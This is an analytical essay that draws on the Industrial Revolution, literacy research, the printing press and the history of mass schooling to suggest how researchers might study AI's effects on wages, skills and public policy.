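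Allen's account is more hopeful than Acemoglu and Johnson's in one respect, because the pause in wage growth ends by itself after enough investment. But this depends on machines needing people to work with them. If an AI system can do a whole job alone, further investment adds substitutes for workers, and the owners' share of income could keep rising. Researchers who want to use Allen's model therefore first need to find out how easily AI replaces people in the work they are studying.

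### How long was the pause, and was there one?

Historians broadly agree on how much money British workers earned but disagree about what it could buy, especially after 1815. Much of the disagreement is over how much of a working family's budget went on bread. Charles Feinstein, whose series Allen used, gave bread and flour about 30%. Gregory Clark at first gave them 18.5%, partly because of a political pamphlet from 1734 that put the share at 12.5%. Clark later raised the weight, but still finds much faster growth in real wages than Feinstein does. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer a price index of Allen's, which is close to Feinstein's.

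Another problem is that most series start from daily wages, and nobody knows how many days a year people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) avoided this in *Unreal wages?* by using the pay of workers hired by the year. They concluded that earlier estimates had understated incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

| Estimate | Growth of real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
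| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, collected these wage estimates and recalculated the growth in output per worker. Newer data put that growth at about 38% over the same sixty years, and even Allen's own method, done correctly, gives 39% instead of 46%. Compared with this growth, Feinstein's figures still show a long pause in wages, Humphries and Weisdorf's show almost none, and Clark's show wages growing faster than output. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two more optimistic wage series. Using Allen's prices and the newer output data, Crafts finds that output per worker rose by 43.9% and real wages by 27.1% between 1770 and 1840, a much smaller gap than writers on AI usually quote.

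Crafts also disputes that workers' share of national income fell. Mill workers spent their wages on bread, but mill owners paid those wages by selling cloth, which was becoming cheaper relative to bread. An owner might therefore have to sell much more cloth to pay a wage that bought only a little more bread. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, wages rose by 39.8% between 1770 and 1840, nearly as fast as output per worker. Crafts therefore estimates that labour's share rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4%. Profits also took a larger share, but at the expense of landlords, whose rents fell from 21.8% of national income in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

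Crafts concludes that economists must look elsewhere for a precedent for technology that slashes labour's share. That seems fair for the national totals, which are too uncertain to support a forecast that AI will hold back average wages for sixty years, or for any other period. But the weavers' losses appear whichever price index one uses, and Crafts calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers devastating. Meanwhile, lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, which suggests that new kinds of work arrived earlier than Acemoglu and Johnson allow. Someone following only the national average in 1820 would have missed both the weavers' losses and the growth of the lower middle class.

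### What to measure

Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for change on the scale technologists now expect, because it may have displaced more labour than any change since. They complain that books on automation usually give that period a few superficial pages, and note that the debate pays less attention to the quality of jobs than to their number.

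If a call centre bought an AI system to draft replies and score every conversation, researchers studying only output would count calls per hour and find an improvement. Applying Acemoglu and Johnson's model would require several more observations, preferably starting before the system arrives.

The researcher would record which tasks staff did before and after, including any new ones, such as handling complaints that the system cannot resolve. Job titles will not show these changes. According to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs*, standard data can fail to capture the jobs that new technologies create. The researcher would measure bargaining power separately, using questions such as whether staff have a union, how many other employers nearby would hire them, and whether anyone consulted them about the software.

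Job quality includes how much control people have over their pace and breaks. Historians have begun to measure it, and Schneider's *Current Working Papers* page lists a published codebook of Historical Job Quality Indicators. Surveillance should be studied separately because it affects pay as well as comfort. Acemoglu and Johnson expect that managers who can watch every minute of work will find it easier to keep the gains. They cite evidence that employers already use digital tools to make people work harder, sometimes making the work less safe. In the call centre, researchers could compare teams whose managers see the scores with teams whose managers do not.

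The dispute over bread suggests using two price indices, one for what workers buy and one for what their employers sell. If AI makes software and advice cheap while rents keep rising, employees could keep their share of a firm's income and still struggle to pay for a flat. What happened to the spinners is a reason to follow people after they leave a job, including those who stop looking for work.

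### Jobs and pay since 2023

Some of the patterns in the model may be visible in the United States. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The study compares white-collar employment with what it would be if its growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued. There are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the missing jobs to employers not hiring rather than to layoffs.

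*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* also looked at job advertisements. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. The report's subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute website says that AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers.

The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had done much with it. But the end of a hiring boom should bring employment back to its old trend, and employment is now well below that trend. The size of the gap also depends on whether the 2005–19 trend would have continued, which nobody can check. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It is a nonprofit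 with more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, as Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

A study from the investment firm Apollo had different results. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude to identify which of 321 American occupations use AI heavily. They then used data from 2015 to 2025 to test whether pay and employment changed more in those occupations after 2023 than in the rest (a difference-in-differences design). Real wage growth in the heavy-use occupations declined by 6.7%, and the study detected no effect on employment. Edlich and Slok infer that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay, which is close to what Acemoglu and Johnson would predict for workers with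 little bargaining power.

The design works only if the two groups of occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel, and there is some reason to doubt that they would have. The decline was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% among service workers, with no significant effect among top earners. American employers had raised low pay unusually fast when they were short of staff after the pandemic, and a return to normal would produce a similar pattern even without AI. Records from one company's product may also be a poor guide to which occupations use AI most.

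The two studies are hard to reconcile, since one finds missing jobs and the other finds lower pay with no loss of jobs. Both could be right, because they group workers differently and cover different periods. Neither yet shows how much of its result AI caused, and most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment at their own firms. Payroll records from similar firms that adopted the same tools at different dates would help, particularly if they showed what happened to the pay of new recruits. But the people whom those firms did not recruit would still be missing from the records, as the spinners were.

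Some policy advice already relies on the argument about power. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. One reason is that workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions, which few Lancashire weavers could do in 1820. Sperling would spend some of the revenue from AI's productivity gains on jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

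## The view that AI resembles writing and print

The comparisons so far have been with machines that make things. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans (2025) instead group AI with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Large models are the systems behind chatbots and image generators, and companies train them on enormous collections of text and pictures.

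On their account, someone who asks a chatbot to draft a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants who wrote similar letters, and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training, because the model is a way of using what all those people recorded. *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how people learn from each other, as writing, printing and sound recording did. Every technology is passed from person to person, but a steam engine changes what people can make and leaves the way they learn from each other largely unchanged.

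Large models are also social technologies because, like market prices, they reorganise information as well as delivering it. When a harvest fails, the price of flour rises, and a baker can respond without knowing why. A model likewise condenses more writing than anyone could read and lets people rework it, for instance by turning a lease into plain English.

If AI does resemble writing and print, researchers should watch more than output and wages. Farrell and colleagues ask whether large models will make culture more uniform, and who will profit from the writing that models depend on. Writers and publishers have always needed each other, and each does better when the other charges less. Farrell and colleagues add that print and markets came to need institutions such as libel law, peer review and deposit insurance, and that people had to work to establish them. They say nobody knows yet whether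 AI will matter as much as print did.

### Summaries and what they leave out

In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi developed the argument around the idea of a coarse-graining, a summary that keeps some features of a complex reality and drops the rest. Prices, exam grades and census categories are all coarse-grainings. In their view, a large model is one too, because it summarises the text it was trained on.

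In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, merchants wanted to trade wheat without inspecting every load, so they agreed on a few broad grades, which made trade much easier. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix good wheat into poor wheat until the blend just qualified for a better grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the scheme looked like a technical matter.

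Farrell and Shalizi place AI in what they call the Long Industrial Revolution, the change of the past two centuries in which societies learned both to run engines and to organise millions of strangers through offices, statistics and national markets. They complain that people who ask whether AI is another steam engine give too little attention to the organising. A researcher who took their advice would study an AI system as one might study the wheat grades, by finding out which information it leaves out and who gains from the omission.

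They decline to forecast much, but their account contains a testable prediction. Developers fit statistical models to do well on average, which tends to make the models worse on rare cases, often with no sign that anything is wrong. Suppose a council uses AI to summarise 5,000 letters about a new road. The summary should be accurate about noise and traffic, but it is more likely to miss the one resident who remembers a mine shaft under the route. That omission would barely affect a score based on average accuracy. Researchers could plant a few unusual letters among the ordinary ones and count how many the summary mentions, repeating the test as models improve.

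### What writing was supposed to do

The literacy thesis is the claim that literacy by itself changes how people think and how societies work. Its best-known source is *The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963), an essay by an anthropologist and a literary scholar.

"The Consequences of Literacy" starts with societies that have no writing, where the past exists only in memory and people adjust it to the present without noticing. In Gonja, a state in northern Ghana, the chiefs of several divisions took turns to rule. Around 1900, people explained this by saying that the state's founder had had seven sons, one for each division. Two divisions then disappeared, and sixty years later people said he had had five sons. A written list would still have had seven names, and someone would eventually have asked about the other two.

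Goody and Watt thought something like this happened in Greece. Once people had written down the poems of Homer and Hesiod, readers could compare passages and find contradictions. Some began to separate myth from history, and later philosophers worked out general rules of argument. The alphabet helped because it was easy to learn. A reader of Chinese needed at least 3,000 characters, while Plato allowed three years for learning to read and write Greek.

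Goody and Watt's essay is more careful than its reputation suggests. They attributed the change partly to trade, imported papyrus and the lack of a strong central government, and doubted that anyone could establish whether the alphabet caused it or merely made it possible. They noted that the Hebrews had used writing for some six centuries before anyone who wished could study an official text of the Torah. In *Rethinking the Goody Myth*, Cole and Cole (2006) show that both admirers and critics went on to treat Goody as if he believed literacy was an independent force, although he repeatedly denied it. They concede that he also wrote passages that are hard to read any other way.

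Too much changed at once in Greece for researchers to isolate the effects of reading and writing on people. To do that, they need a place where people learned to read and write without the other changes that usually come with literacy, especially schooling.

### The Vai of Liberia

Experiments in the 1960s had seemed to support the thesis. In Senegal, the psychologist Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children to group pictures or objects and explain their choices. Children who went to school switched more readily between grouping by colour, shape and use, and gave fuller explanations. Greenfield attributed this largely to written language. But the children who could read had also spent years in a classroom, where they had often practised answering an adult's questions.

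Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, found a way round the problem among the Vai of north-west Liberia, who had invented a script for their language about 150 years earlier. People learned it from friends and relatives, without schools or professional teachers. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by Cole's laboratory, reports that about 20% were literate in Vai and 16% had some Arabic, mostly for reading the Qur'an. About another 6% had learned to read and write English at school. Many Vai could therefore read without a Western-style education.

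Scribner and Cole first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those used in Senegal. People with more years of school did better. People who could read Vai did no better on any measure than people who could not read at all, and being able to read Arabic did not make up for a lack of schooling either.

They then tested a narrower idea, that learning to write makes people more aware of how language works. Vai readers were slightly better at some tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, but showed no general advantage. Scores on the various tasks hardly correlated with each other, which counts against the view that they all measure one underlying ability.

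After a year of this, Scribner and Cole began instead by watching what people did with the script, and designed tests from that. Vai readers wrote and received between one and forty letters a month. They also recorded who had brought what to a funeral, since every gift had to be returned. A letter writer has to remember that the reader is somewhere else and knows less. To test this skill, the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, both face to face and in a dictated letter. Vai readers did far better both times. They nearly always began by saying what kind of thing they were about to describe, as good Vai letter writers do.

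Scribner and Cole based another test on the difficulty of the script, which has no spaces between words and does not mark tone. Readers say strings of syllables aloud repeatedly until they recognise the words. When they played recordings of sentences broken into separate syllables, experienced readers understood them best. When the recordings were broken into whole words instead, this advantage disappeared.

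So literacy did change what people could do, in ways closely tied to how they used it. However, people were not randomly assigned to learn the script, and good explainers may have been more likely to learn it. General cleverness is a less likely explanation, because it should also have shown up in the sorting and reasoning tests.

Literacy may have a broader effect where it has more uses. Scribner and Cole thought that as people apply their skills to more kinds of task, many specific gains might add up to something that looks like a general one. The Vai used their script for fairly few purposes, while an office worker may use AI for many more. The Vai result is therefore weak grounds for assuming that AI's effects on thinking will be narrow, but it gives researchers good reason to find out what people use AI for before choosing a test.

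### Who benefits from reading

The historian Harvey Graff made a related argument about literacy and success in life. *The Literacy Myth* (1979) used the 1861 census of three Ontario cities, which recorded adults who could not read or write, to find out how they had fared. Many illiterate people had steady work, and some owned property. Literate people from disadvantaged groups, such as Irish Catholics, often stayed poor. Class, origin and sex had more to do with how well people did than literacy did.

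The anthropologist Brian Street argued in 1984 that it makes little sense to ask what literacy does apart from the practices in which people read. Street had lived in an Iranian village where men learned to read religious texts at a Qur'anic school. Some of them adapted those skills to lists, labels and accounts when the fruit trade boomed. They had had the skills for years, but these became profitable when the boom came and the men were already in a position to trade.

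Graff's and Street's evidence counts strongly against the literacy thesis as politicians and development agencies have used it, but much less against Goody and Watt, who had said that social conditions mattered. The evidence is also consistent with literacy having some effect. The Iranian traders would have had a harder time keeping accounts if they had been unable to read, even in a good market. For AI, the comparison suggests that two clerks with the same tool and the same skill may gain very different amounts from it if one can ask for promotion and the other's contract is about to end.

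### What a signature misses

Historians often estimate literacy in past populations by counting signatures, because they cannot test people who have died. They treat anyone who signed a document in full as literate and anyone who made a mark as illiterate. The method is practical because people across much of Europe signed or marked documents from the sixteenth century onwards, and everyone faced the same task. Hill reported in *Counting signatures* that the historian David Cressy used it to estimate that about two in three men and nine in ten women in sixteenth- and seventeenth-century England were illiterate.

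Hailwood (2023), in *The Rabble that Can Write*, looked more closely at the marks. They range from initials to single strokes, with drawings of tools, circles and crosses in between, and Hailwood ranks them by how much pen control each requires. Only 2% were indistinct scrawls, which suggests that most people had held a pen before.

Some of these people used only a few letters, a skill Hailwood calls "letteracy". In the winter of 1688–9 a Somerset thatcher named David Webber noticed that someone was stealing his hay. He wrote his initials on twelve scraps of paper the width of a thumbnail, and his wife mixed them into the stack. More hay disappeared, and Webber found three of the scraps on a neighbour's ground, where horses were eating the hay.

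It is less clear what initials reveal about reading. *Reading, Writing, and Initialing (2015)*, a study of women who gave evidence in London courts, treats them as a sign that a woman had begun learning to read. Hailwood gives the counter-example of Frances Coward, a Somerset widow who had witnessed a will with her initials. When asked in 1680 to confirm that the mark was hers, she said she could neither read nor write. Both accounts may be right, since London and rural Somerset offered women different chances to learn.

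Henderson (2024) suspects that signatures understate education particularly in England's industrial districts, which would distort comparisons more than an error that was the same everywhere. If so, part of the evidence that England industrialised without educating its workers results from using signatures to measure education. Henderson proposes using age heaping instead, the tendency of people who are unsure of their age to give a round number such as 40. Age heaping measures numeracy, but Henderson finds that it also tracks reading and writing closely.

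In research on AI, the closest equivalent to a signature is a login. Companies have login records for every employee, but a login shows only that someone opened the program once. It does not distinguish a person who asked for a short poem from one who rebuilt the firm's stock system. Logins could also mislead in Henderson's way. Where managers disapprove of AI, staff may use it on their own phones, and a study of company records would find the least use in the firms where people were hiding it.

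### Presses and the growth of cities

Economists had looked for an effect of the printing press on the growth of whole economies and found none. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at cities instead. VoxEU's summary of the research, *Information technology and economic change*, explains that printers and their customers were in towns, and that a city's size is a fair guide to its prosperity in a period with few better figures. About 200 of more than 1,000 historic cities had a press by 1500.

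Over the next century those cities grew 60% faster than otherwise similar ones. If a city without a press grew by 20%, a comparable city with one would have grown by about 32%.

Printers might have chosen cities that already had good prospects. Dittmar found that the early printing cities had had no advantage before the press arrived, and then used distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had developed the technique, as what economists call an instrument. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get a press sooner for reasons unconnected with their prospects. If the cities that got presses because they were near Mainz also grew faster, the press is the likely cause.

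The inference fails if being near Mainz helped cities in some other way. This is a reasonable concern, because Mainz is on the Rhine, a major trade route. But the Rhine was also there before the press, when the cities that would adopt printing early were doing no better than the rest. Two other limits seem more serious. Growing cities may have drawn in people who would otherwise have settled elsewhere, so the figure does not show how much Europe gained as a whole. Cities with early presses were also more likely to turn Protestant, and some of the effect on growth may have come through religious change. That would still be an effect of printing, but perhaps one that depended on people at the time being ready to fight over what was printed.

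Dittmar could make the comparison because the press took fifty years to reach those 200 cities. ChatGPT became available in most of the world at once, so there are few places without it to use for comparison. Researchers have to look for smaller differences in access, such as those created when Italy's data regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. An employer with too few licences might also agree to hand them out by lottery.

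### Separating the tool from its setting

A chain of care homes might introduce an AI system for writing residents' notes, along with a day's training and a shorter form. If the notes improved, any of the three changes could be the cause, but researchers who compared the homes before and after would credit the software.

The Vai research suggests looking for places that had some of the three but not all. Some homes may have had the training and the new form while they were still waiting for licences. In others, staff may have been using AI on their own initiative with the old form. Comparing these homes with each other, and with homes where nothing had changed, would give a rough idea of what each contributed. Homes would not have been assigned to these groups at random, so researchers would also need to know how good the notes were beforehand.

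They would also need separate measures of access, skill and use. Access means that a carer can open the system during a shift. They might test skill by checking whether the carer notices when a draft gives the wrong dose. To measure use, they would record which notes the carer writes with the system and how often, much as Scribner and Cole counted letters. If the carers have access and skill but rarely use the system, more training will not help, and the manager might do better to check whether there is a computer near the beds.

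The tests should also resemble the work. Cole's laboratory came to suspect that many tests of thinking favoured people who had been to school because the tests were so much like school. Cole and colleagues observed that nobody would expect a master carpenter's measuring and motor skills to make them a ballet dancer. A quiz at the end of an AI course may have the same fault and mainly measure who has taken the course.

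### Text does not act

In a passage quoted by Goody and Watt, Plato has Socrates complain that if you question written words, "they go on telling you just the same thing for ever". AI differs from writing in this respect, because a chatbot answers questions and adjusts its answer to the person asking, which Socrates thought only a speaker could do. But his other complaint, that readers would seem to know a great deal while knowing nothing, applies fairly well to AI.

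AI agents are even less like books, because they carry out tasks. The system in Utah's acne pilot issues prescriptions, which a dermatology textbook cannot do. If AI does the work itself, studies of how people use text may be a poor guide.

Farrell and colleagues reply that large models are not agents in the sense that matters. They grant that someone might one day build an artificial system that explores the world and forms its own goals, but they think a large model is a different kind of thing and that making it larger will not change this. They write that people have always used invented characters to pass on what they know, and that chatbots are the successors to "Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". Shalizi says more bluntly that worrying about a model running out of control makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. In Shalizi's view,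 telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of one.

This concerns what models are, but the objection was about what they do. The patient in Utah gets the cream whether or not the software has goals. The claim that models only give access to what people have recorded has also become harder to defend since 2025. Developers now train systems in programming and mathematics by letting them practise against automatic checks, and these systems have produced programs and proofs that nobody had written down.

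Their own comparison with bureaucracy gives them a better reply. A tax office has no mind, yet it sends out bills and seizes property. Farrell and Shalizi remark that people have long spoken of markets and bureaucracies as if they had intentions, and have still managed to study them. An AI agent that handles insurance claims is much more like a claims department than a book.

The literacy research applies best where a person reads what the AI produces and decides what to do. Where people hand over whole tasks, the skill to study is supervision, meaning how well they give instructions and check results. The Vai findings suggest that an accountant who spends a year supervising an agent that reconciles accounts would become better at supervising it but no better at reconciling accounts. To find out, researchers would have to test both skills before and after the year.

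## Rival explanations of mass schooling and what each would predict for AI

The Vai taught each other to read without government help, whereas states built mass schooling deliberately and eventually made it compulsory. Mill owners bought steam engines to make a profit, but a government that paid for village schools had to wait years for any return, and it is not obvious what return it wanted. A researcher who uses schooling as a precedent for AI therefore has to decide why governments built schools. If they wanted skilled workers, one would expect quite different public programmes for AI than if they wanted obedient subjects or were copying their neighbours.

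### Schools for industry

*The Origins of Primary Education Regimes* recounts the philosopher Ernest Gellner's argument that industrial economies needed mobile, flexible workers and that national primary schools emerged to supply them. England fits this view poorly, since it industrialised first but trailed much of Europe in schooling. The economic historian Joel Mokyr wrote that England led the Industrial Revolution "despite, not because of, her formal education system".

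Becker, Hornung and Woessmann (2011), in *Education and Catch-up in the Industrial Revolution*, suggested that schooling might matter more for countries that adopt inventions from elsewhere. They tested this on 334 counties in Prussia, which began to industrialise in the mid-1830s using largely British technology. Simply comparing schooling with factories would be misleading, because factories can pull children out of school or make parents rich enough to keep them there. The study therefore used school enrolment in 1816, before the factories came, as an instrument for later education, much as Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument for the printing press.

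In 1849, only 1.8% of Prussians worked in factories, and each extra year of average schooling in a county was associated with a share 0.18 percentage points higher. At that rate, factory employment would have been about a third lower if every county had had as little schooling as the least educated ones (1.9 years instead of 5.2). By 1882, 11.6% of the population worked in manufacturing, and a literacy rate ten percentage points higher was associated with a manufacturing share 1.4 points higher.

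The effect came from basic schooling; upper secondary schools and universities made no detectable difference. It appeared in metalworking and in newer trades such as rubber and paper, where workers had to adapt to less familiar methods. Education did not seem to matter in textiles, perhaps because new textile machines resembled the old ones and the mills employed many children.

The link between early schooling and later industry is well documented, but its cause is disputed, because counties with good schools in 1816 may have had other advantages too. Becker and colleagues controlled for towns, looms, mining, roads and sheep, and got similar results when they followed the same counties over time. They concede that no such test can establish the cause beyond doubt. *Education and Industrialization in Prussia* (2013) argues that they left out relevant variables, and that the effect of schooling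 disappears once these are included.

Even if Becker and his co-authors are right, their study does not support Gellner. Prussia already had schools in 1816, about twenty years before it had many factories that needed skilled workers. Schooling may therefore have helped industry without having been introduced to serve it.

### The race between education and technology

American high schools are a better case for the demand explanation. From the 1820s to 1914, clerks' pay rose relative to production workers' pay, as large firms needed more office staff and few children could get to a high school. High schools spread quickly from about 1910. By 1940 the typical young American had graduated from one, and the pay gap had narrowed.

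Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, explain such changes by supply and demand. New technology raises employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges raise the supply. When demand grows faster, the extra pay that educated workers earn (the premium) goes up, and when supply grows faster it comes down. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020), in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, estimated this relationship for American graduates from 1914 to 2017:

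ln(college wage ÷ high-school wage) = (1 ÷ σ) × [D − ln(college workers ÷ high-school workers)]

D is the relative demand for college workers, and σ measures how easily employers can substitute between them and workers without college degrees. They put σ at about 1.62, so a 10% rise in the relative supply of college workers lowers the college wage premium by about 6%.

| Period | College premium (% a year) | Relative supply of college workers (% a year) | Implied relative demand (% a year) |
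|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–39 | −0.56 | 2.57 | 1.66 |
| 1939–59 | −0.51 | 2.63 | 1.80 |
| 1959–79 | 0.07 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| 1979–99 | 1.19 | 2.28 | 4.21 |
| 1999–2017 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 2.28 |

The college wage premium fell by 0.22% a year between 1939 and 1979 and then rose by 0.72% a year until 2017, a swing of 0.94 points. Between the same periods, annual growth in the supply of college workers slowed from 3.07% to 2.13%. Dividing that slowdown by 1.62 gives 0.58 points, or 62% of the swing. On this estimate, slower growth in the supply of college workers contributed more to the premium's rise after 1979 than faster technological change did.

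Nobody observes demand directly. The figures in the last column are the values that make the equation fit the data on wages and supply, so they may also reflect weaker unions or a lower minimum wage. Autor and colleagues call it puzzling that implied demand grew more slowly from the early 1990s, just as computers were spreading through offices. The framework also explains less of the recent rise in inequality. Rising returns to education account for 75% of the increase in wage variance between 1980 and 2000 but only 38% of the increase since then, much of which has been among college graduates.

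The race explanation also does not specify how quickly people build schools in response to a wage gap. In the United States, the gap had been widening for most of a century before the high school movement began.

### Schools for obedience

Paglayan (2022), in *Education or Indoctrination?*, points out that public primary schooling usually emerged, and mostly expanded, under undemocratic governments. That timing does not fit the explanation many political scientists used to give, which was that democracy spread schooling because poor people who won the vote would demand schools for their children. In Europe and Latin America, central governments became involved in primary schools about a century before their countries became democracies. Across the countries that did become democratic, about 70% of children were already enrolled just before the change.

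Her explanation is that rulers built schools to teach obedience, usually after a rebellion frightened them. Reformers had long argued that children who learned to respect authority would grow into peaceful adults. Other elites thought this too expensive in quiet times, but a revolt convinced them that soldiers and police might not be enough. Frederick II of Prussia, who made rural schooling compulsory in 1763 after peasant revolts in the previous two decades, wanted children to learn enough religion and morals not to steal or murder. He complained that if they learned too much, "they rush off to the cities".

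Paglayan tested the theory on 40 countries in Europe and Latin America between 1828 and 2015. If the theory was wrong, civil wars should have reduced school enrolment or left it unchanged, since they destroy buildings and drain treasuries. In undemocratic countries, enrolment averaged 20% before a civil war. Twenty years later, it was 11.2 percentage points higher than expected from the experience of countries without a war. Banking crises had no similar effect, so the increase probably wasn't just the result of governments attempting reforms after any shock.

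Chile's congress rejected national school laws in 1843 and 1849, although the idea was already popular with reformers. In 1859 the mining province of Atacama led a revolt that the government narrowly contained. President Manuel Montt had barely mentioned primary schools in his two previous annual speeches. A month after the revolt ended, he told congress that its most urgent task was to create a system of schools to correct the masses' "bad habits", and congress passed a national school law in 1860.

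The new state schools were concentrated in Atacama. Paglayan estimates that the province would have had 26% fewer of them if it had not challenged the government. The schools taught Catholic doctrine, so they were hardly a concession to rebels who wanted the Church out of public affairs. The needs of mining do not explain them either. Neighbouring Coquimbo also had mines, but its rebels were easily beaten and it gained few schools.

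This is strong evidence about Chile, though much of it depends on a single province. The evidence across countries is weaker, because countries that had civil wars were often going through other upheavals too, and enrolment reflects both what parents wanted and what governments offered. Paglayan also limits the claim to governments' motives, which leaves open whether schools made anyone more obedient.

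### Schools because other states had them

In *The Political Construction of Mass Schooling* (1987), the sociologists Francisco Ramirez and John Boli noted how similar national school systems had become. They argued that European states built schools as part of nation-building while competing with one another. That competition produced a shared idea of a proper country, which included a national school system. Governments everywhere adopted the idea in the twentieth century, whatever their economies needed.

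Boli, Ramirez and Meyer (1985), in *Explaining the origins and expansion of mass education*, had already criticised the main alternatives. They objected that theories that schooling sorts workers into jobs or keeps the poor subordinate do not account for how universal it is. A need for clerks would be little reason to send every shepherd's child to school. Schofer, Ramirez and Meyer (2020), in *Societal Consequences of Higher Education*, likewise call mass education in Europe largely a political enterprise, tied to reform movements that were turning subjects into citizens.

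The dates of compulsory schooling give this view some support. EHNE lists Greece in 1834, Spain in 1857 and Italy in 1859, none of them an industrial power, and the United Kingdom as a whole only in 1880. There was also a lot of deliberate copying. Victor Cousin from France, Horace Mann from the United States and Domingo Sarmiento from Argentina, then working for the Chilean government, all visited Prussia's schools and recommended them at home.

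A government may copy the appearance of a school system without copying what makes it work. Pritchett (2020) considers imitation a strong candidate for explaining why schooling expanded, and adds that it can help poor teaching persist, presumably because a ministry can point to its classrooms and enrolment figures whether or not children learn. Across countries today, the number of years young people spend in school is almost unrelated to how well pupils do in mathematics.

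Imitation explains timing much less well. Chile's reformers were familiar with Prussia's schools in the 1840s, but it took a civil war to get their law passed. The two explanations fit together fairly well if reformers took the design from foreign examples and won the votes for it because of fear of unrest at home. Fear of foreign powers could have the same effect. After Prussia defeated France in 1870, French enrolment and spending rose faster in the decade before primary schooling became free.

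### Expectations for AI

Economists already apply the race between education and technology to AI. Research on AI appears to have made little use of the other two explanations. The expectations below are inferences that none of the historical studies draws. They concern any public programme meant to help a whole population live with AI, such as a compulsory school course, free access to a chatbot or retraining for adults.

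| If governments act from | Who would act first | When | What they would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for skill | Places where employers pay more for people who can work with AI | After the pay gap has opened, perhaps long after | Courses that raise pay, with employers involved |
| Fear of disorder | National governments that have recently faced unrest | Within a few years of the unrest | Central control over what children learn about AI, and what AI tells them |
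| Imitation | Governments that want to look modern | Soon after a leading country acts | Similar strategies and courses everywhere, with few checks on results |

Some early evidence fits imitation. Canada published a national AI strategy in 2017, and dozens of countries with very different economies followed within a few years. But they may all have been responding to the same news about the technology. A researcher could test these explanations by comparing the texts. Countries solving their own problems should have written rather different strategies, with a farming country's plan dealing with crops, for example, and a banking centre's with fraud. Shared paragraphs about world leadership would suggest copying.

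The fear-of-disorder explanation could be tested as Paglayan tested it in Chile, by looking at where the government spends its money. Suppose a government offers AI courses after protests over lost office jobs. If the aim is to supply skills, the courses should be most common where employers have vacancies. Courses meant to restore calm should instead be most common where the protests were hardest to contain, and should spend more time on trusting official information than on using a spreadsheet. The explanation could apply to democracies too. APSIA, an association of schools of international affairs, reports that Paglayan sees a recent American example in the 1776 Commission, which Donald Trump created to promote "patriotic education" after the protests of 2020.

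One of Paglayan's conditions, that rulers be willing to wait for results, may not carry over to AI. Rulers used schools because they thought children easier to shape than adults, but a child of six takes years to become a citizen. A government can now influence what people believe more quickly by regulating the chatbots that adults already use. China's 2023 rules, for example, require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If other governments did the same after unrest, their motive would match her theory, but a researcher who counted only education programmes would miss it.

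Party politics would affect who ends up in charge of an AI programme. *The Political Origins of Primary Education Systems* (2013) found that liberals and social democrats usually centralised schooling in democracies, while right-wing authoritarian parties did so in dictatorships. Central control of an AI programme would therefore reveal little about its purpose unless we also knew who imposed it and what they put in the syllabus.

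### Training many engineers

Governments may also want to know which kind of education would help a country use AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies bring economic power to the countries that spread them most widely, which are not always the ones that invent them. Spreading them takes large numbers of competent engineers who can adapt a new technique to ordinary firms. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had many of the best scientists, especially in chemistry, but the United States trained mechanical engineers more broadly and made wider use of machine tools. For the same reason, Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because more of its universities can train AI engineers well.

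This agrees with the Prussian study about breadth. But Becker and his co-authors found that elementary schooling mattered and universities did not, whereas Ding's engineers usually needed some advanced training. Both may be right, since a factory needs a few people who can set up the machines and many who can follow written instructions. However, Ding has only a few industrial revolutions to compare, and countries that trained many engineers also differed in many other ways.

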